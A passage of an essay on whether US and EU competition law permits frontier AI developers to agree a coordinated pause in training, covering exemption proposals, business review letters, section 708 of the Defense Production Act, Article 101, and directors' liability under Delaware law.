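In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Several replies in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argue that existing law is enough. One expert admits that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful cooperation but sees little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". Another would prefer the government to regulate frontier AI in advance.

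Most of the experts reject an exemption but would welcome guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC. One points to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubts that the law lets courts and agencies weigh lost competition against safety at all, given *Professional Engineers*, and fears that companies would soon ask them to weigh every other social goal too. That expert still prefers guidance to a statute, because an agency can withdraw guidance when the technology changes. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without one.

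Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is right about testing, research and incident reporting. It is less clear that his argument covers a promise to stop training, which is the part of Amodei's plan that needed help from the government.

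Other critics think an exemption would mainly benefit the companies already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

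Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on who has to obey it. If four developers stop while the rest continue and catch up, stopping hardly protects the four. A law that stops everyone at once would let the companies with the best models keep their lead until the slowdown ends. An antitrust exemption that also let the leaders discuss prices, customers or access to chips would harm competition even more. Congress could avoid much of this by exempting only talks about named safety measures and requiring the companies to publish whatever they agree on.

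In 1990 Congress gave American broadcasters, cable companies and television producers a three-year antitrust exemption so that they could draw up joint guidelines on violence in their programmes. The exemption did not allow them to organise a boycott, and it did not require anyone to accept the guidelines. The main networks issued joint standards in 1992. The exemption was close to the narrow waiver that Amodei requested, but a network gave up far less by cutting a violent scene than a developer would by halting its largest training run.

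### Lawful ways to slow down together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an early scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all analyse the problem, and each could resume once it met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, relying on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. They recognised that competition law might be an obstacle, and the 2026 talks have made that obstacle more concrete, particularly for the contract version.

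The developers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the Department would state whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. (The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.) During the Covid-19 pandemic the Department promised to answer some requests within a week, so it can act quickly when it wants to. But even after a favourable letter, subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, and the Department could change its mind. One of the Chamber's experts wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

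Companies usually set technical safety rules through a standards body. Such a body could, for example, define a test for whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, and developers could agree not to release a model that fails. The body has to be open and fair to everyone the standard affects. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote against approving plastic pipe. A jury awarded the plastic pipe's manufacturer $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. If the largest AI developers wrote a test that only they could afford to run, smaller companies would have a similar complaint.

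Federal law gives some extra protection to joint research. Companies that notify the government of a research venture pay only single damages if a court later finds that they broke antitrust law, and the court has to use the rule of reason. This protection would suit a shared laboratory for alignment research but not a pause, because the statute does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, except as needed to protect confidential information.

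Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing statute closest to Amodei's waiver. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies when there is a threat to national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the FTC and then find that the government could not reasonably achieve its purpose with less damage to competition. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

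Unlike a business review letter, a section 708 agreement would also protect developers from antitrust lawsuits by subscribers. Congress wrote section 708 chiefly to increase the supply of things the country needed, so it would be odd to use it for an agreement to produce less. A president could argue that a model capable of large cyberattacks threatens national defence, but one who describes limits on AI as part of a conspiracy is unlikely to do so.

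States can also displace competition law if they clearly adopt a different policy and actively supervise it. California could in principle set up a board of public officials to approve developers' joint safety measures. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a North Carolina board that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market was not immune, because it was run mostly by practising dentists and the state did not actively supervise it.

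Legislation would be the safest route. If a statute required every developer to stop training above a certain size, they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. A statute would also cover companies that had refused to join a voluntary pact, though not developers abroad. It could be slow to pass, which is presumably why Altman did not want to wait.

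### The European Union

A pause that affected European customers would also have to satisfy Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording describes a halt to training better than anything in the Sherman Act does. The European Commission has applied the article to companies that did not fix prices. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

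But Article 101(3) allows an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement between makers of washing machines to stop producing the least efficient models. It counted the benefit to society of lower pollution as well as customers' savings on electricity. European law is therefore somewhat more open than American law to the argument that a restriction protects the public. The washing machine agreement was still much easier to justify than an AI pause would be, because customers could go on buying better machines.

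### What a director may sign

An agreed pause keeps a developer from losing customers to its rivals, which is both the financial argument for it and the legal argument against it. In the earlier example, a pause cost a developer $30 billion less if its rivals stopped too. A board can tell its shareholders that the agreement protects this money, but a competition authority would regard customers' freedom to switch to a better model as what the Sherman Act protects. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would reassure shareholders, but a lawyer for the subscribers could also quote it against the developers.

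The same problem arises in board minutes. The minutes of an ordinary Delaware corporation might record that the agreement is good for the company because it will keep rivals from taking its customers during the pause. In an antitrust case, those minutes would be among the claimant's best evidence. Leaving the point out would weaken the directors' financial case for the agreement. They would do better to base that case on preventing the accident that the pause is meant to avert, which is a legitimate reason under company law and less damaging under competition law. Directors of a public benefit corporation can avoid the problem more easily because they may record that they acted for the public, but this would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

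The developers could sign the six-month halt and then lose in court. If the jury found that the slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for 40 million people, their loss over six months would be $480 million. Tripled damages would be $1.44 billion, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A developer that paid the whole sum would still be more than $28 billion better off than if it had paused alone, so someone who thought only about shareholders' returns might still advise it to sign.

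The *Massey* rule against breaking the law for profit stops directors from taking that advice if they know that the agreement is illegal. An exculpation clause would not protect them, so a shareholder could bring a derivative suit to recover the $1.44 billion from them personally. Company law can therefore forbid an agreement to pause because it is illegal, even if every shareholder would gain from it.

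It is unclear whether Section 1 allows rivals to postpone a dangerous product together, and experts disagree. Directors who honestly think a narrow agreement is lawful are not knowingly breaking the law, so they are not acting in bad faith, even if a court later disagrees with them. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on advisers chosen with reasonable care. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he saw a legal risk, not that he knew a particular agreement would be illegal.

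The position changes if the lawyers tell the board that the agreement is plainly unlawful, or that executives are already discussing release dates with competitors. That advice is a red flag about a breach of law, and directors who ignored it could face an oversight claim. The contract would also be of little use to the developers, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements. If one company secretly restarted training, the others could not sue it for breaking its promise.

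A board that wants an agreed pause therefore has a strong reason to ask the Justice Department before it signs anything. A favourable letter would be good evidence that the directors acted honestly, even if subscribers sued later. Asking carries some risk, because the Department might reply that it would challenge the agreement. That reply would not settle the law, but directors who signed after reading it would find it much harder to say they had believed the agreement was lawful.
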